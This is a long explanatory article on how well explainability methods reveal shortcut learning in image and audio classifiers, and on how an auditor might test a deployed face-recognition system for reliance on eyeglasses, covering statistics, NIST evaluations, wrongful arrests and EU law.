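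The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no useful warning when the images lacked the tag. The high values for guided backpropagation support this, but the other methods had values of 0.32 to 0.42, which is fairly weak similarity, so their maps did differ between the two kinds of model. Maps from two normal models trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much, but the measures do not include that comparison. In practice, an investigator also has no normal copy of the model to compare with.

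### Concepts and training examples

TCAV, which measures how a class score responds to a chosen concept direction, gave fewer false alarms. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and found no such reliance in normal models. It missed the blur even when they tested for it.

When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV scores showed no statistically significant difference between normal and cue-reliant models. A model can respond normally to the wrist and still use the tag. Similarly, an investigator who tested a face-recognition model only for beards, hats and make-up could get ordinary results from a model that relied on glasses.

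The researchers also looked for a way to choose the concepts automatically. One method, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests groups of similar segments with TCAV. But its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for stripes or blur.

They also tested a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It estimates how much the model's error on a test image would change if a training image were given more weight in training. When the test image contained the planted cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for models that relied on the cue than for normal models. The investigator would still have to choose a test image with the cue and notice what the top-ranked training images had in common.

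A common quality check for such rankings measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose in models that relied on the cue, presumably because the images of that class shared it. The check could therefore make a defective model's explanations seem better than a normal model's.

### Would people reject the model?

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people to judge the dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious cues. Participants saw predictions with one of three kinds of explanation, or with none, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

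| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Cue-reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Training-image ranking | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

An asterisk marks a mean that differs statistically significantly from that of the group without explanations. Because the researchers tested means, significance does not always match the medians.

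Only TCAV lowered the median rating for the cue-reliant model below the midpoint of 3, and only when participants had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was effective for people who did not already know about the cue.

The medians support the claim that people without a warning did not clearly reject the cue-reliant model, but not the broader claim that the explanations were useless. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, unwarned participants gave the cue-reliant model a median rating one point lower than the normal one. Those who saw no explanations gave both models a median rating of 4. The training-image ranking lowered the ratings of both models equally, so it seems to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

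The evidence for TCAV is also weaker than its median of 2 suggests. With TCAV explanations, the ratings for the two models differed by one point with or without the warning, and the warning lowered both ratings by a point. Warned participants who saw no explanations rated the cue-reliant model higher than the normal one. A one-point difference could therefore easily be due to chance. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. For example, the ratings 1, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 both have a median of 3.

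The two user studies also measured different things. Ribeiro and colleagues counted the students who named snow, whereas these medians summarise ratings of whether people would recommend a model. Someone could notice the tag and still give a 3, or give a 1 for an unrelated reason.

Asking people which explanation they prefer cannot replace either test. In *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar surveyed 101 people about models that estimate age, gender and facial expression. For each of eight questions, such as why a model had estimated that someone was in their 40s, participants chose the explanations that helped them most. The options were heat maps, images reconstructed from the model's internal numbers, and images that show what parts of the network respond to.

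Most people in the survey preferred heat maps, but those who had implemented both deep learning and explanation methods preferred images of the patterns that parts of the network respond to. The models had no planted shortcut, so the survey could not test whether the popular explanations were right. People might be satisfied with a clear heat map that highlights the eyes even if the model had relied on the eyeglass frames.

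### Tracing a missing cue to the training images

The 2022 study's hardest condition was an image that lacked the planted cue. A heat map of such an image cannot highlight the cue, but the training images still contain it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore drew heat maps on the training images instead. Their method has two steps:

S = cos( ∇L(test image), ∇L(training image) )

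heat = the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels

L is the model's error on an image, and ∇L is the direction of weight change that would increase that error fastest. If S is close to 1, a small training step that reduces the error on the training image will also reduce it on the test image. The second step finds the pixels in the training image that most affect S.

To test a method that finds the training images with the most influence on a prediction, researchers put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep and trained a model to distinguish sheep from cows. The model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which gave no clue to the problem. The new method identified sheep with red squares as the most influential training images, and its heatmaps mostly highlighted the squares.

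The ranking alone would not have been very informative, since the training images of sheep had the square anyway. The heat on the square is more useful. When Bacha and George increased the share of training images with the square, accuracy on sheep fell and the heat rose, as it should if the method tracks the model's reliance on the square.

The researchers also checked the maps on a standard set of small photographs. They kept only the 10% of a training image's pixels with the highest values in the map, replaced the rest with average values, and trained the model on the result for one step. This reduced the error on the chosen test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. Keeping the highest-valued pixels worked significantly better than keeping random ones until the researchers kept 70% of the image.

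This could help explain why a face-recognition model rejects a man who has taken off his glasses. But the investigator would need the model's training photographs as well as its weights. The method would also need adapting, because the people a recognition model compares are usually not in its training data. The first formula could use the match score instead of the error on a test image. Bacha and George also knew about the red square in advance, so their experiment does not show whether someone who didn't know about it would have recognised it as the problem.

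### Naming shortcuts in sound recordings

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (September 2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes tested whether software could name a cue without a hint. They trained models to recognise five kinds of sound. They planted the cues by choosing recordings in which two sounds naturally occurred together, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they also trained a comparison model on recordings without the second sound.

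They then tested, with and without the second sound, each model trained on paired sounds. The score in this table is the average of two accuracies, one for recordings of the main sound and one for all other recordings.

| Main sound and planted cue | Score with cue | Score without cue | Shortcut learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Yes |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Yes |
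| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Yes |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Yes |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | No |

To find the shortcuts, the researchers divided each recording into tenth-of-a-second segments and masked different combinations to see which ones affected the model. They kept the most important 10% of each recording and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models described what remained. A text model then looked for descriptions that recurred across 30 recordings of one class but were absent from the others. The system reported a concept only if it appeared in the results from at least three audio models.

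It reported "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking" for three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, wind, it reported only "continuous sound", but an investigator who then listened to the recordings might identify the wind. It did not report the planted cue for any of the six models that had not learned a shortcut.

The result is promising, but the experiment was small. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of about 19% to 99%, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% even though there were no false alarms in six models. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for preparing the recordings and based their main results on one.

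"No false alarms" also refers only to the planted cues. For the applause model trained without laughter, the system reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" as well as "applause". The researchers found that half of the 30 recordings had labels for music, which can sound like a beep when cut short, and that the audio models had mistaken dense applause for an explosion. They suggest that such concepts may reveal further shortcuts, but they did not remove the sounds to check. An investigator who didn't know which cue to look for would have to test every reported concept.

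An image version could crop the hottest heatmap regions from many falsely matched pairs and have several vision-language models describe them. Unlike GPT-4o in the earlier experiments, these models would receive only the regions that had influenced the recognition model's output. The crops would often contain both frames and eyes, so an investigator would still need to edit the glasses separately.

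### From finding a shortcut to correcting it

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps fix the model. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on nine small data sets, most of which had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the more heavily biased sets, the cue matched the label in 98% of images. One was the set of smiling and unsmiling faces described earlier, in which smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark.

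The uncorrected smile classifier was right on 94.0% of the validation images, where the watermark still predicted the answer. Its accuracy was 51.3%, about the same as guessing, on a test set where the watermark did not predict the answer. Accuracy was 7.3% for the worst of the four combinations of smile and watermark.

Four of the methods need labels that show which images contain the cue:

- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on a small, balanced set of images.
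- Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors.
- P-ClArC removes the cue's concept direction from the model's internal numbers.
- RR-ClArC retrains the model with a penalty for responding to that direction.

The researchers tried these methods with the true labels and with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps. The remaining method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), needs neither set of labels. It edits each image until the model changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has also changed. If only the watermark has changed, the edited image goes into the training set with its original label.

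The table shows the average accuracy across the four groups in the smile task:

| Correction method | True labels, % | SpRAy labels, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 57.5 | 54.0 |
| Group DRO | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| P-ClArC | 65.9 | 64.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| CFKD | 79.6 | 79.6 (no labels needed) |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine data sets. It left accuracy unchanged at 75.4% in one set of tissue images, and the researchers could not work out why. Even in the smile task, accuracy in the worst group was only 51.2% after the correction.

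SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine data sets. Its labels were almost perfect when the cue was the brightness of a plain background, but it performed much worse on the smile and hair-colour tasks (see the previous section).

Choosing the settings for each correction method was also difficult, because the validation sets usually contained only two images from each rare group and a setting could look good by chance. With SpRAy's labels on the smile task, one version of RR-ClArC would have done about as well as the best version with true labels, but the researchers chose a much worse one based on the validation images.

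CFKD's results also depend on a very well-informed teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. In face recognition, a human teacher would see that a match had disappeared after an edit to the glasses and confirm that the two photographs still show the same person. This is easy if the edit leaves the face unchanged, but much harder if the editing software has also altered the eyes.

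### Does the 2022 verdict still hold?

The later studies support the finding by Adebayo and colleagues that explanations are more useful for confirming a visible cue than for finding a subtle one. SpRAy did best with a bright or dark background, and the audio system identified laughter and speech more clearly than wind. None of these studies has overturned the finding that people easily miss a cue such as blur.

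The claim that explanations do not reveal unknown cues now looks too broad. The audio system found planted sounds without being given a description of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already used SpRAy in 2019 to discover that a model relied on the padding around aeroplane photographs. Both results came from comparing many explanations, whereas Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested individual heat maps and lists of concepts chosen beforehand.

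The studies also define an unknown cue differently. For the heat maps in the 2022 study, it was a cue missing from the images examined. The audio recordings contained the cue, but the software wasn't given its name. Bacha and George's images lacked the cue, but their method could use training images that contained it. An investigator checking for reliance on glasses should therefore include many photographs with glasses, even before having a reason to suspect them.

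The 2022 study tried to measure whether people who did not know about the cue could find it from the explanations. None of the newer experiments did this. The audio system comes closest, but its researchers knew which words in its output to look for. None of the experiments planted glasses as a cue in a face-recognition model, so their success rates do not directly apply to one.

### How false alarms add up

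A method that finds most shortcuts can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. If 5% of face-recognition models rely heavily on glasses, and a method flags 80% of those models but also 30% of the rest, about 88% of the models it flags do not rely heavily on glasses. The rates in this example are invented because the similarity values in the 2022 study cannot be converted into rates.

Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the shortcut and the method flags 40 of them. It also flags 285 of the 950 models without the shortcut. The share of flagged models that really have it is:

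40 / (40 + 285) ≈ 12%

A flag still raises the probability that a model relies on the shortcut from 5% to 12%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1.5%. But anyone who rejected every flagged model would be wrong about seven times out of eight.

The share of flagged models that truly have the shortcut depends heavily on how common the shortcut is. If 30% of models had it, 53% of the flagged models would be true cases. Many more models probably have a slight dependence on glasses than a serious one, so it is important to define the shortcut before testing, for example as glasses raising the false match rate at least tenfold.

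A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the investigator edits the glasses in the 325 flagged cases, and this test detects 90% of the real shortcuts and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. That leaves 36 true cases and about 14 false ones, so 72% of the confirmed models have the shortcut. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Heavy frames that hide the eyes could mislead both tests, which would lower the share.

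Searching for unknown cues makes false alarms more likely because it involves more tests. An investigator who tested whether a model relied on each of 40 attributes, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, would expect two false alarms even if the model relied on none of them. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%.

Few studies have tested enough models without the shortcut to measure false-alarm rates well. To be 95% confident that a method's rate is below 5%, researchers would have to test it on at least 59 such models and get no false alarms. The audio study had six such models.

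## Auditing a recognition system already in use

The researchers who planted shortcuts had full access to the model, and most also had its training data. Someone auditing a border gate or a police search system often has much less access, because the vendor keeps the model private and the operator controls the photographs.

### What each level of access allows

Each level in this table adds to what the auditor could do at the levels above it.

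| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Decisions only | Add or remove glasses and count the decisions that change |
| Candidate lists | Check whether glasses on the probe bring more wearers up the list |
| Match scores | Measure the size of each change, and draw heat maps by masking |
| Embeddings | Remove a glasses direction, or train a sparse autoencoder |
| Full model | Draw heat maps from gradients, and run TCAV |
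| Training data | Trace errors to training photographs, and train a comparison model |

An auditor who sees only whether the system accepts or rejects a pair of photographs cannot see most changes in the match score. If the threshold is 0.30 and adding glasses to one of two photographs of the same person lowers their score from 0.90 to 0.50, the system accepts the pair both times. To look for such an effect, the auditor could gradually blur the other photograph until the system rejects the pair, once with the glasses and once without. If the system rejects the pair at a much lower level of blur with the glasses, the glasses are probably lowering the score.

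A police search may return a ranked list of candidates without scores. An auditor can still count how many of the candidates wear glasses. Suppose the auditor runs a few hundred probes without glasses, and on average 15 of the 50 candidates on each list wear them. If the average rises to 25 when the auditor adds glasses to the same probes, the glasses are moving other wearers up the list. Age and gender can't explain the rise, because the people in the probes haven't changed. The test only works if enough gallery photographs show glasses.

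An auditor who can see match scores can use many more explanation methods. In *XAIface*, a report on a European project to explain face recognition, Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues distinguish methods that require knowledge of the network's architecture from those that require only its inputs and outputs. CorrRISE, which darkens random patches of a face, and LIME both require only inputs and outputs. However, Galdi, Mirabet Herranz and colleagues (2023) warn in *Explainability Protocol and Methods (v2)* that LIME's simple approximation of the model can be misleading and that its explanations are sometimes unstable. An auditor should therefore run such methods several times with different random changes to the image.

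With embeddings, the auditor can remove the glasses direction without editing any photographs, if the vendor explains how the system compares embeddings. FAME and the other gradient methods require the full model. With the training data, the auditor could also check how often each person wears the same frames across photographs, a pattern that could have led the model to rely on them. This extra access mainly helps the auditor find a cue or explain where it came from. An auditor who already suspects glasses can measure their effect with match scores alone.

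### What the tests cost

The basic glasses test compares each pair of photographs four times, with glasses in neither photograph, only the first, only the second, and both, so 1,000 pairs take 4,000 comparisons. Making heat maps for the same pairs by masking each photograph 500 times takes 1,000 × 2 × 500 = 1,000,000 comparisons.

The XAIface toolkit uses 1,000 masks for CorrRISE, which would double that figure. It also includes FV-RISE, a similar method that masks only the probe but uses 10,000 masks. The table shows how long these runs would take and what they would cost on a remote service, using invented rates of ten comparisons a second and a tenth of a cent per comparison.

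| Test on 1,000 pairs | Comparisons | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four glasses conditions | 4,000 | 7 minutes | $4 |
| CorrRISE, 500 masks per photograph | 1 million | 28 hours | $1,000 |
| CorrRISE, 1,000 masks per photograph | 2 million | 56 hours | $2,000 |
| FV-RISE, 10,000 masks on the probe | 10 million | 12 days | $10,000 |

It makes sense to run the glasses test on every pair first and then draw heat maps for only some of them. At 500 masks per photograph, heat maps for the 50 pairs whose scores changed most and 50 whose scores hardly changed would take 100,000 comparisons.

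The auditor can compare embeddings without going back to the vendor's service, and so can use each one in many comparisons. If the 1,000 pairs show 2,000 different people, the glasses test needs 4,000 embeddings, two per person, one with glasses and one without. From these, the auditor can calculate match scores for 1,999,000 pairs of strangers who both wear glasses.

### How many false matches are enough

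An auditor who sees only decisions needs many pairs of photographs because false matches are rare. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, 100,000 impostor comparisons give about 10 false matches. If glasses double the rate, another 100,000 comparisons with glasses in both photographs give about 20. Even if glasses had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 20 would occur by chance about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.9 to 4.3, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a fourfold increase.

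With a million comparisons in each condition, the expected counts are 100 and 200 false matches. The interval narrows to about 1.6 to 2.5, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A much larger effect would show up with fewer comparisons. If glasses raised the false match rate a hundredfold, 1,000 pairs would produce about 10 false matches instead of the expected 0.1.

Match scores reduce the number of pairs needed because every score carries some information, including those far below the threshold. Suppose again that strangers' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.07, and that glasses raise all of them equally. A rise of 0.0125 is then enough to double a false match rate of one in 10,000. With 1,000 pairs in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

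0.07 × √(2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0031

so the rise is four times its standard error. An auditor counting false matches would need about 480,000 comparisons in each condition for equally strong evidence. But this advantage depends on the assumption that glasses move the highest scores as much as the average ones, and only the highest scores cause false matches.

These calculations also treat the comparisons as independent, which they are not if the same face appears in more than one. A man whose face resembles many others can produce a whole cluster of false matches. If an auditor compares every possible pair among n people, the variance of the measured false match rate is

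variance = (σ² / N) · [1 + 2(n − 2)ρ]

N is the number of pairs, σ² is the variance of a single outcome, and ρ is the correlation between two comparisons that share a person. With 1,415 people, N is about a million. If the chance that a comparison is a false match rises from 0.01% to 0.11% when another comparison that shares a person with it is a false match, then ρ is about 0.001 and the bracket is about 3.8. The million comparisons then carry only as much information as about 260,000 independent ones.

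Very large tests reuse the same faces in many comparisons. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) made 195 billion comparisons from about 883,000 photographs, so each photograph appeared in roughly 440,000 of them. Comparing the same people in more ways soon stops improving the estimates, so the auditor should recruit more people instead. The auditor can get realistic confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of people, rather than of pairs, and recalculating the rates each time.

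NIST also measured false match rates at eight levels of demographic similarity, from strangers paired at random to strangers of the same sex, age group and country. An audit that compares real eyeglass wearers with non-wearers needs to match people in a similar way, because the two groups may also differ in age and sex.

### What NIST tests

According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the agency now divides its work on faces into two programmes. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests whether software can identify people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) tests whether it can analyse an image. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* lists recognition projects on one-to-one and one-to-many matching, demographic effects, face masks, paperless travel and twins, but none specifically on eyewear.

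Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025) tested eyewear detection separately in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, giving 25 algorithms mugshots of people with and without glasses. The algorithms missed 0% to 26% of the glasses and wrongly reported glasses in 0% to 33% of the photographs without them. The second range is imprecise, as every figure in it is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only 24 photographs without glasses.

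For sunglasses, the researchers used photographs taken in natural settings and sorted the lenses into opaque, semi-opaque and transparent. They used a rank correlation, where −1 is perfect, to measure how well each algorithm's output followed that order. The best algorithm reached −0.85, and two scored 0.06, which is no better than guessing.

These tests measure how well algorithms detect glasses, not how glasses affect a match score. A company's algorithm could detect every pair of glasses even if its recognition model relied on them heavily. An auditor can still use detection to sort a large collection into photographs with and without glasses, but should check a sample of the labels by hand because the algorithms vary so much.

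NIST's overall quality score is more closely related to recognition. NIST tests it by checking whether discarding the photographs with the lowest scores reduces the false non-matches made by 15 accurate recognition algorithms. Software could do better on this test by giving low scores to photographs in which sunglasses hide the eyes. Detecting glasses that make strangers look alike would not improve its result, because the test doesn't count false matches.

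### Glasses in identity photographs

An international standard for face image quality, ISO/IEC 29794-5, includes a check that the eyes are visible. In a presentation, Yang (2023), of NIST, matched this check to the tests for sunglasses and eyeglasses. Another presentation, *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025), gave the example of passport photograph software that tells the applicant to remove their glasses if it detects them.

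A rule against glasses in passport photographs affects which errors an auditor should look for. A traveller may still wear glasses at the gate, so only one of the two images of that person shows them. The likely error is then a false non-match. False matches between two people in glasses should be rare, since the passport photograph in every comparison shows none.

Police searches differ from passport checks because both the suspect and the people in the gallery may be wearing glasses. At least some of the mugshots in NIST's test images include them. An auditor of a police system should therefore focus more on pairs of different people who both wear glasses, while an auditor of a passport gate should focus more on pairs of images of the same person in which only the live image shows glasses.

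### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face-recognition errors as of March 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, published in June 2026, puts the number at more than a dozen. Both counts can include only cases that became public, so neither gives an error rate for police searches.

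Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that his lawsuit against the detective could go ahead. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. Osorio alleges in his complaint that the department's own policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads.

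Other cases also turn on how police used the match:

- Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon in 2023, although he told them that he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News reports that a face-recognition match was the key evidence against his alibi.
- US Marshals arrested a woman named Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports her $10 million lawsuit against the city of Fargo and a detective. Her complaint alleges that police had no corroborating evidence, according to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.
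- Porcha Woodruff spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists notes that surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant.

An auditor cannot tell from a wrong match alone what caused it. ID Tech's account of the Kentucky ruling does not include which features of the two faces produced the match, and the legal dispute is about what the detective did afterwards. Glasses might have contributed to some of these errors or to none.

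To investigate a particular case, an auditor would need the exact probe image, the gallery photograph, the match score or candidate list, the threshold and the software version. They could then edit any glasses out of both photographs and run the search again. If the wrongly arrested person fell from first place to 200th, the glasses were probably decisive, provided the edit did not change the rest of the face. If police had kept only a printout naming the top candidate, the auditor could not run this test.

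### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes many uses of face recognition as high-risk, including remote identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. The Act's biometrics category excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be.

Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. A supplier that knew its system often failed on people in sunglasses would presumably have to tell its customers.

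Article 14 requires human oversight, including awareness that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. For remote identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this two-person requirement disproportionate, they can lift it by law for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

People also have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of decisions that rely on a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Other laws can restrict this right. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear whether this includes which parts of a face raised the match score. An authority might meet the requirement by explaining that the software suggested a candidate and two officers confirmed the match.

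The duties on transparency and oversight do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes amendments, in force since July 2026, that moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the EU market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them later. But for systems intended for public authorities, suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

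The date for the right to an explanation is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new schedule as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86, which contains the right, is in a later chapter. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the delayed sections. The right will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

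The amendments also extend the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, which might help an auditor who has to match strangers by ethnicity. Orrick notes that such use must be strictly necessary, and that organisations must first consider non-sensitive or synthetic data. Synthetic faces can be a poor substitute because generated strangers may already look too much alike, as the tests of edited images showed.

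### XAIface: a toolkit and its legal analysis

Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues combined four explanation methods in a public demonstration for the XAIface project. A user picks two photographs, can apply image compression or a beauty filter, and sees ArcFace's decision with the explanations.

CorrRISE and FV-RISE produce heat maps without access to the model's internals. FV-RISE starts with masks of 5 × 5 cells, each about 22 pixels wide on a 112-pixel face, which is too coarse to separate eyeglass frames from the eyes.

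The third method, LIBF, describes patches around parts of the face such as the eyes, cheeks and forehead. A simple, interpretable classifier then uses the patches from two photographs to decide whether the photographs match. Because LIBF makes its own decision, its explanation applies to that decision and not necessarily to ArcFace's. LIBF also has no patch for glasses, so it would probably attribute their effect to the eyes.

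The remaining method looks for patterns across many pairs of photographs. It estimates age and gender with separate software and checks whether those estimates are wrong more often when ArcFace makes a mistake. An auditor could use a glasses detector instead and compare how often glasses appear in false matches and in correctly rejected pairs. If glasses are more common in the false matches, the auditor could edit the photographs to test whether the glasses cause the errors.

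Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues also examined the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. When its rules on automated decision-making apply, the organisation must give the person meaningful information about the logic involved. Legal scholars have disagreed about whether this includes an explanation of the individual decision. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, an adviser to the EU's top court argued that it does, and that the explanation should include the relevant factors and their weights. The court's judgment did not explicitly discuss the point.

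The researchers suggest that heat maps may be one way to meet this standard, because they show which regions affected the result and how much. But a heat map highlighting the area around the eyes would not show whether the system had used the person's eyes or their glasses. Someone challenging a match would find it more useful to know that the score was 0.34 with the glasses and 0.10 without them, when the threshold was 0.30. Because the standard calls for information that helps people challenge a decision, this comparison arguably meets it better than a heat map.

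### Outside the model

Before a face-recognition model receives a photograph, other software in the system finds the face, crops it and may reject the image. If a quality filter rejects photographs of people in glasses, an audit based only on stored match scores will miss those rejections. An auditor should submit the original photographs to the full system and record every rejection. If the vendor allows it, the auditor should also send images directly to the model and compare the two sets of results.

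Human reviewers can also repeat the model's mistake. The students in Kramer and Ritchie's experiment seem to have treated matching glasses as evidence that two photographs showed the same person. If a search system returns a stranger in similar frames, a detective may find the match convincing for the same reason. An auditor could test this by giving reviewers the same candidate lists with the glasses left in or edited out and measuring how often they choose the wrong person.

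An audit also goes out of date when the vendor updates the software, because a new model may respond differently to glasses. In the March 2026 round of NIST's one-to-one test, half a dozen returning developers submitted new algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The auditor should record the software version and the operator's settings, keep a private set of test pairs, and repeat the 4,000-comparison test whenever the software or settings change. The settings matter because a new threshold can change the decisions even if the model stays the same.

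### Explanations from the vendor

Vendors may offer their own heat maps or written reasons instead of access to the model. These can be wrong even if the vendor is honest, for example because the explanation software approximates the model badly or was built for an earlier version. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

An auditor with access to match scores can check a vendor's written reasons with the faithfulness test described earlier for vision-language models. The same test works for heat maps if the auditor measures the heat on the frames instead of counting mentions of glasses. If the frames are no hotter in pairs whose decisions depend on the glasses than in pairs whose scores hardly change, the vendor's maps do not show when glasses affect the decision.
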